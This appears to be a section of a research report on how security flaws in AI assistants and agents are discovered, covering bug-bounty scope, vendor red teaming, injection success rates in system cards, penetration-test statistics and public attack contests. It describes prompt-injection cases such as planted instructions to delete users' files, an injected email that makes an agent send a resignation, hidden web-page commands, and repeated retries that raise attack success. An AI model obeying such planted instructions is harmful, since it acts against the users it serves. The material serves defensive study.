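A bounty programme's scope is the list of products and kinds of flaw it accepts reports about. If a flaw is out of scope, a bounty hunter has no financial reason to look for it. Someone who finds it anyway may not report it, and if they do, the vendor can close the report without a payment or a CVE number. The flaw then has no recorded discovery date, and studies of bounty records can't count it. Slack rejected PromptArmor's report of a flaw in Slack AI, which would have gone unrecorded in the same way if PromptArmor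 had not published its own account.

Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the 264 AI vendors they examined paid for reports of security flaws. Another 16% had a policy for accepting reports but did not pay for them, and 8% offered only a contact address. Companies that make the underlying models did best, with only 8% having no way to report a flaw, compared with 68% of companies selling platforms for data science and machine learning.

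Policies that mentioned AI almost always accepted reports of flaws that gave someone unauthorised access to data. They were much less consistent about weaknesses in the model. Prompt injection was accepted by 71% of the 14 policies that took a position on it, and jailbreaking by 27% of the 11 that did. These samples are small, but a higher rate for prompt injection is plausible because a successful attack usually harms someone other than the person typing.

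Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the finder had not shown enough harm, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the result was hard to reproduce. Four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't fix the problem directly. Google argues against paying for jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", which is a fair reason to keep jailbreaks out of a security programme. Being unable to fix a flaw is a worse reason to exclude it, because users may have to live with that flaw the longest.

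OpenAI's rules have moved towards accepting these reports. In 2023 the company excluded model safety issues from its bounty, saying they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In March 2026 it opened its safety bounty, which accepts prompt injections that take over a victim's agent, even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The safety bounty still excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes pays invited researchers to look for particular kinds.

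To earn a reward under the safety programme, an attack must work at least half the time. This threshold helps the staff who check reports, because a model can respond differently to the same text. But an attack that works much less often can still be dangerous, and it might never earn a reward. If an attack works one time in ten and the attacker tries it on 20 people, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming the attempts are independent.

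Under what it calls shared responsibility, GitHub treats prompt injection as the user's problem if it arrives in content "the user chose to feed to an AI tool". The same reasoning applies to someone who downloads and runs a malicious project. GitHub hosts more than 600 million projects and can't vouch for them all.

However, the comparison with running a stranger's program is weak. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a stranger's code wants to know what the code does, often to decide whether to trust it. They haven't agreed to let the assistant follow instructions in the code, and they may have no way to see that it is doing so.

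GitHub still invites reports of ways to bypass its actual security controls. CamoLeak bypassed a block on outside images, so it would probably still qualify. A similar theft through a feature with no such block might not, even though it would be easier to carry out.

Changes in what bounty programmes accept also affect trends in reported flaws. Piao and colleagues found that seven companies changed their rules on AI in 2023 and at least twenty did so in 2024. When a programme starts accepting a kind of flaw, reports of it will rise even if the flaw is no more common than before. Bounty records from before 2023 contain few AI flaws partly because few programmes accepted them.

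The same researchers compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving AI vendors. Most incidents involved harmful content, whereas the policies focused on technical flaws, so the public and the bounty programmes are recording largely different problems.

### The flood of reports in 2026

Language models made it much easier to write a bug report that looks convincing. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, closed the project's bug bounty in early 2026 after dozens of reports that didn't show a real flaw, according to ITPro. Google warned in March about reports of invented or trivial bugs, Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

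Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme on 1 October 2026. Automated submissions had risen sharply and "the vast majority" were not valid, according to Google as quoted by Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. The programme opened in 2022 and covers software such as the programming language Go and Angular, a toolkit for building websites. Google promises an update in early 2027. Meanwhile, researchers can try its other programmes. The programme for AI products is separate from the open-source one.

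The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely shared open-source software, also paused its payments. But HackerOne, quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, attributed the pause to a shift in the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Better filtering can deal with false reports, but it can't help maintainers who have more real flaws than they have time to fix, and paying for more reports would add to their backlog.

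GitHub kept its programme open but divided it in two. For reports from 27 July 2026, it pays researchers with a good record three to four times as much as everyone else (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can earn an invitation by finding one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium or seven low ones. A newcomer without a sufficient score on HackerOne can submit up to four reports while building a record. GitHub no longer pays for minor reports that lead to a fix but show no significant security impact, and sends the finder merchandise instead.

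These rules favour people with a record, whereas Maillart and colleagues recommend bringing in new people. In the CVE catalogue, most of the 2026 credits went to people or organisations with no earlier credit. GitHub's compromise is reasonable, because a programme gains nothing from newcomers if its staff can't read the reports it receives. Still, an experienced researcher from another field may not bother with GitHub for a quarter of what a regular earns. There is no data yet on whether the change has led newcomers to report fewer real flaws.

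Other vendors changed what they reward. Google cut some payments for flaws in its Chrome browser and asked for short reports with proof that a bug exists, as Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* explains. OpenAI now pays a higher multiple for good reports, which suggests it still wants more of them. OpenAI employs people to check reports about its own products, but volunteers maintain much open-source software, so the same surge in reports does more damage there.

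A flood of reports can lengthen a flaw's latent period if the programme closes or becomes discouraging and puts off the person who would have found the flaw. If that person does send a report, a long queue lengthens the time from report to fix instead. A count of accepted reports doesn't show either delay.

### Should a flaw found with a public model count as already known?

If one person can find a flaw by asking a widely available model, so can someone else, which undermines coordinated disclosure.

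In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to an open-source security mailing list in April 2026, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw reported with a model's help, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. He also worried that companies might train their models on what researchers type, which could help later users find the same flaw. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that the bigger risk was that others would find the same flaw independently, and that flaws reported with a model's help "should be considered already publicly known". He added that maintainers should use only models running on their own machines when they prepare a secret fix.

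Their case is strongest for open-source code. Anyone can give the same files to the same model, and people who ask similar questions about them may well get the same answer. Maintainers can also publish a fix that users can install immediately. Their case is weaker when the finder contributed a lot of skill, as the ReLeak team did.

The possibility that someone else will find a flaw does not mean that it is already known. At RAND's old rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days is about 1.4%. If language models have raised the annual rate to 50%, the chance is 16% over 90 days and 5.5% over 30. Secrecy would be pointless from the first day only if other people found most flaws within days. Some flaws may now be found that quickly, but nobody has published a rate.

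These figures are better evidence for shortening the period of secrecy than for eliminating it, provided that the vendor can fix the flaw in time. Immediate publication also shows every attacker where to look, including those who would never have asked a model, and the comparison with a public flaw leaves out this risk. Customers of a hosted assistant can't install a fix themselves, so until the vendor acts they can only turn the feature off, if the vendor lets them.

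Bounty programmes could settle much of this because they receive duplicate reports. If a vendor published how often a second person reported the same flaw, and how many days later, others could estimate the rate of rediscovery for its products. A high share of duplicates would also suggest that bounty hunters using the same few models are searching the same places, in which case newcomers would add less variety than they did in 2016.

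A flaw that a public model could find is still undiscovered if nobody has used one to look for it, though it may not stay undiscovered for long.

### Flaws that users notice first

Ordinary users don't search for flaws, but there are many of them and they use the product with real data, so they are well placed to notice visible problems, such as a stranger's name on the screen. Korman noticed the gap in Copilot's audit log in much the same way. Users usually post about these problems on social media or complain to customer support, neither of which reliably produces a dated security report.

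On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history and posted screenshots. No earlier report of the leak is publicly known. OpenAI took the service offline and found a bug in an open-source library that handled stored data. The company said a change to its servers early that morning had made the bug much more likely to cause errors. OpenAI then discovered that the bug might also have exposed some payment details of 1.2% of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

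The problem went unnoticed for hours after the server change. The bug in the library was older, but it hadn't visibly affected ChatGPT users before. This was an ordinary software bug, with no prompt injection and no attacker. Users saw the conversation titles because the product displayed them. The payment problem was harder for users to notice, and OpenAI found it itself.

In July 2025 journalists found thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about health and other private matters. Each user had ticked a box that allowed search engines to find the conversation, but many evidently hadn't understood what this meant. OpenAI removed the option at the end of the month. The box worked as described, so a bug bounty hunter who reported it would probably have earned nothing.

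Users can't easily notice a zero-click attack such as EchoLeak, because the assistant still gives them an ordinary answer. Even when a product has millions of users, it's possible that none of them will find the flaw.

### Flaws that attackers find first

Attackers look for flaws that can get them money, access to secrets or attention, and no scope rules restrict them. They can use an attack that works only occasionally, and combine an AI feature with a flaw elsewhere in the company. The flaws they find become public when a victim notices damage, an investigator finds traces, or the attacker wants publicity.

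An attacker exploited a weakness in Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, before anyone had publicly reported it. In July 2025, the attacker used an access token that had too many permissions and added instructions to the source code of the assistant's extension for a popular code editor. The instructions were for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon included them in a version it released on 17 July. According to Amazon, an error in the added code stopped it from running, and no customer lost anything.

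The episode became public six days after the release, partly because the attacker talked to the press about Amazon's poor security. The token was a conventional weakness in how Amazon built the product, and testing the model's resistance to planted text would not have revealed it. But the agent's ability to delete files made the weakness far more dangerous.

Researchers can look for attackers' methods without waiting for a victim by searching for the instructions attackers plant. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of the public web for known patterns of prompt injection. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, did the same with 1.2 billion web addresses that a public archive had collected in October 2025. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to exclude articles and tutorials about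 the subject.

They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. The next table shows what the instructions were for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
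| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing a visitor as an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Website owners, who weren't attackers in the usual sense, had written about 78% of the instructions themselves, often to keep automated visitors from copying their content. About 70% of all the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display. Job applicants had planted 48 instructions to promote themselves, much like the candidate in David C's example.

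The researchers then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a heading or a hidden comment from the main text.

Together, the two measurements may explain why users seldom report prompt injection on the web. An assistant that read a million randomly chosen pages would find about eight with planted instructions. Even at the 8% rate, it would probably obey none of them, and the instructions would rarely be attempts to steal anything.

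These rates don't describe a skilled attack on a chosen victim. Most of the instructions were crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. A search for known phrases would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which Aim Labs worded as if to a person. The archive also contains no private mailboxes or company files, where the most damaging attacks on Copilot, Slack AI and Rovo took place. And an attacker targeting one company can test wordings on a private copy of the same assistant before sending anything.

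## What vendors find by testing their own products

An attacker can practise on a private copy of an assistant, but the vendor can start months before launch and has the source code and design documents. Outsiders can't easily judge how well vendors use this advantage, because vendors publish success rates for selected attacks but rarely say how many flaws they found and fixed before release.

### Six methods and what each can reach

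| Method | What testers do | Most likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Map how data and permissions move through a design | Dangerous connections, such as strangers' text next to private data | Coding mistakes and features added later |
| Code scanning | Run a program over the source code | Ordinary bugs | Harm that arises when every part works as written |
| Manual red teaming | Attack the running product by hand | Chains of several weaknesses | Attacks that work once in hundreds of tries |
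| Automated attackers | Have a model write, try and revise injections | Wordings that the product obeys | Anything outside the scenarios they practise on |
| Regression suites | Rerun stored attacks on each new version | Old flaws that have come back | New attack classes |
| Hired penetration tests | Pay an outside firm to attack for a set period | Problems that staff have stopped noticing | Flaws outside the contract, or too slow to find within it |

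Threat modelling can start before anyone has written code. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, gives the example of a small internal service that can read far more of a database than it should. An automated tool may detect the bad configuration, but a person is more likely to ask why the service has such broad access.

This method suits AI features because the damage depends heavily on what the vendor connects to the model. A diagram of GitLab Duo Chat could have shown that a single answer might combine strangers' comments, private code and outside images. But the diagram must be up to date, since one drawn at the assistant's launch would have left out merge requests, which GitLab connected later. Czarniak recommends repeating the exercise after the product is built, and warns that company documents are often stale or contradictory.

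Code scanners look for dangerous patterns in source code, and many now use language models. Czarniak explains that these models do best when a test has a clear result, such as a crafted input that crashes a program. They do worse with a missing permission check, because nothing crashes and finding the flaw requires knowing what the designers intended. Most of the flaws in the table of dated cases are closer to the missing permission check. For example, Copilot loaded an image through Bing without anything crashing.

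A scanner built on a language model can have the same weakness as the AI products it checks. An attacker can hide a comment in the code that tells the scanner to ignore a flaw.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is the most detailed account of a vendor finding flaws in its own live agent. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent, rewarding the model for successful attacks so that it would make more like them.

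The attacker writes a possible injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns everything the agent did, along with its step-by-step reasoning. The attacker revises and retests the text several times before finalizing it. The agent's reasoning can show the attacker why an attempt failed. OpenAI doesn't show the full reasoning to outside researchers, who may see only that the attempt failed.

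The trained attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI says the attacker found a new class of prompt injection and strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. The company retrained the agent on the successful attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all users.

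Atlas launched on 21 October 2025, and OpenAI published its account on 22 December. If the new attacks already worked on the launch version, they went unnoticed for at most 62 days. The actual time must be shorter, because OpenAI had trained and shipped a fix before publishing, but it doesn't say when it found the attacks.

Outsiders had found other weaknesses much sooner. Two days after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that several people had posted successful injections against Atlas on social media. One used buttons on a web page that secretly copied text to the user's clipboard. OpenAI had been building defences since long before the launch, but its early testing left these gaps. Its later testing found attacks that outsiders had not reported.

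OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks its system found, how many attempts it made or how often it succeeded, so nobody can compare its results with those of the human testers. Anthropic says human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks. Both companies' claims can be true, since OpenAI says only that its attacker found some things people had missed. But OpenAI also points out that an automated attacker improves whenever its underlying model does, so Anthropic's comparison may not hold for long.

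### What a success rate measures

Anthropic publishes more detailed figures than its competitors. The figures appear in system cards, which developers release with a new model to describe how they tested it. The next table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, both with extended reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards | Scenarios broken on Opus 5, without and with safeguards |
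|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13, then 4 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1, then 1 |
| Web browsing | 129 | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% | 11, then 0 |

Each percentage is the share of all attack attempts that succeeded. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks. The safeguards include probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The safeguards in the browser test also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

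The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large, but an average over all attempts can hide scenarios where attacks succeed much more often. In the computer-use test, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario, where the attacker's success rate was 7.5%. Successes in the coding test were also concentrated. If the roughly 45 successes had been equally likely in every scenario, about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one, but only 13 did. Anthropic can see which tasks are weak and work on them, but readers of the card can't tell which they are.

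Attackers also succeed more often when they can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that in a computer-use test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two figures correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in the later computer-use tests, so a single scenario would change either one by about seven points.

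It is unclear whether the Opus 5 figures are too high or too low. Gray Swan reused a coding attacker it had trained on earlier models, so one trained against Opus 5 would probably do better. But Anthropic notes that the attacker could practise on the exact scenarios and make many attempts, whereas real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and risk detection with every try. These limits apply less to a widely sold assistant, which attackers can practise on in private.

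The 0% in the browser test applies to auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Claude Cowork, the desktop agent used in the test, always runs the probes, but auto mode is optional. Anthropic left out the configuration with probes alone, so the table has no figure for customers who don't use auto mode.

The browser test also shows that what vendors find depends on what they test for. Anthropic designed the test for products such as its Chrome extension, and it checks whether the model obeys instructions planted in a web page. Even if the model had ignored every planted instruction, the extension would still have had the fake-click flaw that Manifold Security found.

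Results for later models are less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls the model the company's most robust so far on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

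### Other vendors' figures

OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. According to VentureBeat, its card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, covered injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection. Its score of 97.13% against indirect injection means that about one attack in 35 succeeded. This rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.56%, because the two companies used different attacks and scenarios.

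A shared benchmark allows a fairer comparison. Gray Swan built one with several model developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes, using 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models in a public contest. Anthropic reports that an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models as released to the public, so the setup did not favour Claude in that respect.

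A benchmark of stored attacks is a regression suite, and it becomes less useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped using an earlier one because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. The company also warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security. Live testing by outsiders can partly make up for this. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, included results from a one-week paid contest. When Opus 5 came out a month later, its contest was still being set up.

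Google publishes less. VentureBeat found that its model card for Gemini 3 gave only relative improvements, and the site's June 2026 comparison of four developers had no injection results from Google. But Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said in May 2025 that it continuously runs automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Defences that did well against fixed attacks did much worse against attacks that could adapt.

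Microsoft's AI red team reported in January 2025 that it had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. In one, the team found an ordinary software bug, an outdated video-processing component that could let an attacker reach internal systems. The team published lessons and case studies but no total of the flaws it found. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that tracks where data came from and uses fixed rules to block indirect injection. Fixed rules are easier to test than a model's judgement because they should give the same result every time.

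Some vendors report how much testing they did instead of what it found. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions 5,000 hours of work by 400 outside testers, according to VentureBeat. That averages 12.5 hours each, which is enough to try many known attacks but probably not to develop an exploit chain like EchoLeak from scratch.

None of these figures counts flaws. The 45 successes in the coding test may come from one weakness or from a dozen. A low success rate doesn't show whether the finished product has an exfiltration channel, and closing such channels fixed several of the flaws in the dated cases.

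### Commissioned penetration tests

Companies that build assistants on somebody else's model often hire a firm to attack those assistants. Cobalt, which sells such tests, reports in *The AI Pentesting Pulse* that its testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and LLM applications high or critical in severity, compared with about 12% in traditional software. The ratio between the two rates was 2.7 in each of the last two years.

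That ratio compares the share of findings rated serious, not the number of serious flaws per product. Cobalt's *Inside the 2.7x Problem*, which promotes a talk on the same data, states that LLM applications produce serious vulnerabilities "at 2.7x the rate of any other asset type", but the percentages don't support this. Suppose testers find 25 flaws in an assistant and rate 8 of them serious (32%), then find 100 flaws in an old web application and rate 12 serious (12%). The old application has a lower share of serious findings but more serious flaws.

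Prompt injection made up 37.6% of what Cobalt's testers found in LLM applications, about twice its share of the open-source advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled. Hired testers attack the assembled application, with its real data and permissions, and can report problems that would never qualify for a CVE record. They report to the customer, so outsiders seldom see the details. Public databases therefore probably understate how common prompt injection is in working products.

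Customers had resolved 38.4% of the serious flaws found in LLM applications, the lowest rate for any type of product that Cobalt tests. The rate for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was 77.3%. At 38.4%, about 1.6 serious AI flaws remain open for every one that a customer fixes, although Cobalt says the number is two.

The median time to resolve a serious AI finding rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 in 2026. Cobalt argues that this is good news, because customers used to fix only the easy flaws and have now started on those that need a design change or help from a supplier. The resolution rate rose by 17 points, which fits that explanation.

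The rise also has a possible statistical explanation. The median covers only resolved findings, which were about 21% of the total in 2025 and 38% in 2026. If customers resolve the quickest findings first, and all findings are ranked from quickest to slowest, the median falls about 11% of the way through the list in 2025 and about 19% in 2026, so it would rise even if nobody had slowed down. Because more than 60% of findings were still open, neither 19 days nor 36 days is the time a typical flaw takes to resolve.

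Cobalt also surveyed 450 security leaders and practitioners. Among security teams, 78% said purely automated scanners had missed critical flaws. Only 9% of respondents were open to fully autonomous testing, down 20 percentage points from a year earlier. Cobalt sells tests by human experts, so it benefits from these answers. The answers also concern scanners that mostly send one question at a time, which are much weaker than an attacker like OpenAI's.

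The survey also gives reason for caution about any company's description of its own security work. Among leaders, 57% believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

Cobalt's figures can't be used to estimate how long flaws go unnoticed, because they don't separate tests before launch from tests of live products and don't include the age of a flaw.

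### Why the public record can't settle who finds more

A flaw that a vendor catches before launch has a latent period of zero and normally gets no CVE record, advisory or write-up. Public data therefore understate how many flaws internal testing finds, possibly by a large margin.

Two invented products show the difficulty.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws before any testing | 100 | 10 |
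| Flaws the vendor fixes before launch | 92 | 2 |
| Flaws present at launch | 8 | 8 |
| Flaws outsiders report in the first year | 6 | 6 |
| Flaws nobody has found after a year | 2 | 2 |

Both products have the same public record, with six flaws found by outsiders and none by the vendor. But A's vendor caught 92% of the flaws before launch and B's vendor caught 20%. In general, if a vendor catches V flaws before launch, outsiders find O afterwards and U remain unknown, the share that the vendor caught is

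V / (V + O + U).

Outsiders know only O. If each vendor also published V, outsiders could calculate V / (V + O), which is 94% for A and 25% for B. These figures are slightly too high because they leave out the two unknown flaws, but outsiders could still use them to tell the careful vendor from the careless one.

But the customers of A and B face the same number of flaws. A badly built product that is tested well may be no safer for users than a well-built one that is tested poorly. A high catch rate would show that the tests work, which matters for pre-deployment assurance, but a buyer also needs to know how many flaws the tests missed.

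On the other hand, a flaw found by outsiders is usually one that internal testing missed, and such flaws are the best public evidence against relying on a vendor's own tests. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all have skilled security staff, yet outsiders have found serious flaws in products from all four.

An outside report does not always mean that the vendor's tests missed the flaw. OpenAI said it already knew of the problem behind one ChatGPT flaw, and a Microsoft employee shares the credit for CoSnitch. A vendor may also know about a behaviour and accept the risk, or introduce the flaw in an update after the main tests. Users are exposed either way, but better tests would not have helped if the vendor knew about the flaw and left it open.

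Missing a known problem is much stronger evidence of weak testing than missing one that is hard to find. The image loading in GitLab Duo Chat was a known problem by then, and an ordinary regression suite could have tested for it, whereas the ReLeak attacks took an experienced team with AI agents.

Outsiders also have more time. A vendor may test a feature for a few weeks before launch, while thousands of people can examine it for years afterwards. If an outsider finds a flaw 300 days after launch, that doesn't prove that outsiders find more flaws per hour of work, since nobody counts the hours they spend without finding anything.

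The number of CVE records issued by vendors has grown faster than the number issued by third parties, but the vendor that issues a record may not have found the flaw. Internal and external testing are also becoming harder to tell apart. OpenAI plans a security sprint in which outside researchers will use AI to test its products (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Both the company and the researchers could reasonably claim credit for flaws found during the sprint.

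### What a vendor would have to publish

The most useful missing number is how many flaws the vendor found in each AI feature before launch, broken down by severity, attack class and testing method. The vendor would need to set its counting rule in advance. Otherwise it could count one weakness once or count each of the 45 successful attacks on it, whichever looked better.

A vendor should say when each flaw that its staff found after launch was introduced and when it was discovered. Researchers could then directly compare, for the first time, how long flaws go unnoticed when a company's own staff find them and when outsiders do. OpenAI could give these dates for the Atlas attacks without revealing how the attacks worked.

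The vendor would also have to check each outside report against its internal records as they stood on the day the report arrived. If outsiders sent 40 valid reports in a year and the vendor already knew about 10 of the flaws, its internal testing had missed the other 30. For each of the 10 it knew about, the vendor should say how long it had known and why it had not fixed the flaw.

These counts mean little unless readers know how much testing was done. Finding no flaws in 20 hours is much weaker evidence of security than finding none in 5,000. The vendor should publish the hours its testers worked, the number of automated attempts, and any features or connectors it added after the tests ended.

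Vendors have understandable reasons not to publish what they find. Details of an open flaw help attackers, and a company that reports 92 flaws looks worse than one that reports 2, even if the difference is that it tested harder. Vendors could avoid helping attackers by publishing only totals, after the flaws are fixed. An independent auditor with access to internal records could make the comparison less misleading by confirming how hard each company had looked. Keeping such a count is manageable, since Anthropic already keeps one for the flaws its models find in other people's software.

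## Attack trials that measure the effort needed

A flaw that takes 40 hours of skilled searching to find can turn up in a day or stay hidden for most of a year. Twenty people who each spend two hours a day attacking the product reach 40 hours on the first day, while one person who spends an hour a week takes 280 days. As a rough rule, if a flaw needs H hours of searching and people attack the product for a total of r hours a day, its latent period is H/r days.

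The dated cases show only how long each flaw went unnoticed. GitLab Duo Chat's 300 days could mean that the flaw was hard to find or that hardly anyone was looking. An attack trial helps to separate these two explanations. The organisers choose a target, set people or a program to attack it, and count the effort spent before an attack succeeds.

Organisers of attack trials can measure effort by counting participants, hours or attempts, but none is a perfect measure. A participant may try for anything from ten minutes to a month. Hours reflect effort more closely, but organisers usually have to estimate them. A server can log every attempt exactly, but an attempt may be anything from a reworded sentence to the product of a day's thought.

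### Public contests against agents

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran what was then the largest public contest of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a set of rules. In one, the agent was a clerk with access to 100 patients' medical records, and participants had to obtain someone else's record. They could type an attack into the chat or plant it in data the agent would read. The agents ran on 22 models, and the organisers hid the models' names.

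Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 900 each. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29, and participants broke every model in every scenario. Indirect injection worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

Attacking a model takes far less effort once somebody has found a good attack. The organisers replayed 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. Trying one attack per scenario made the models break the rules in 20 to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, this rose to nearly 100% for most models. These results measure the effort needed to copy an attack, as many criminals do, but not the effort needed to find one.

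The $171,800 in prizes also affected the results. Participants earned money for the number of successes, speed and being first, so someone with a working attack could do well by adapting it to the next scenario instead of looking for a new kind of attack. The prizes averaged about $2.80 per success, so these results aren't comparable with ordinary bounty reports.

Gray Swan held another contest in late 2025, this time only for indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that in most scenarios an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action without its reply giving the user any hint of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

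That is one success in 31 attempts, nearly the same as in the spring, but the average is not very informative because the rates for individual models differ widely. Attacks succeeded about once in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and about once in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were also far fewer distinct weaknesses than successes. One participant submitted 63 almost identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

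CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests are a better test than a fixed list of attacks, because people adapt to each defence as real attackers do. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, helped to analyse the data. But how demanding a contest is depends on who takes part. Gray Swan ran further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, and on 20 October its *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge. By then, attacks from the contests succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

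*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows why that figure is weak evidence of safety. The team at Google DeepMind had 16 AI agents attack a model together, sharing notes and their best results. In all 100 scenarios, agents running on older Gemini models failed to break the newest one, Gemini 4 Argon, within 150 attempts. Agents running on Argon itself broke it in 13 of those scenarios within the same limit. A measure of effort is therefore meaningful only for a stated kind of attacker.

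The researchers switched off the defences around the Gemini models, and the attacker's goal was a random, usually harmless action. A model trained to recognise harm might therefore resist a real theft more often than it resisted the attacks in this test.

### How the chance of success grows with attempts

If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

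P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100, 87% after 200 and 95% after 300. The second hundred attempts add much less than the first hundred because, in most cases, an earlier attempt has already succeeded.

An attack that rarely works on any single attempt can still be likely to succeed eventually. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) gives both measures for Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection. Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. For indirect injection, individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios.

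Real attempts are not independent, however, because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Successful attacks therefore tend to cluster in the easier ones. In the contest of late 2025, participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios that counted. If the success rate had been 0.5% in every scenario and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Another hundred attempts at one of the 24 unbroken scenarios would probably have had a lower chance of success than the formula predicts.

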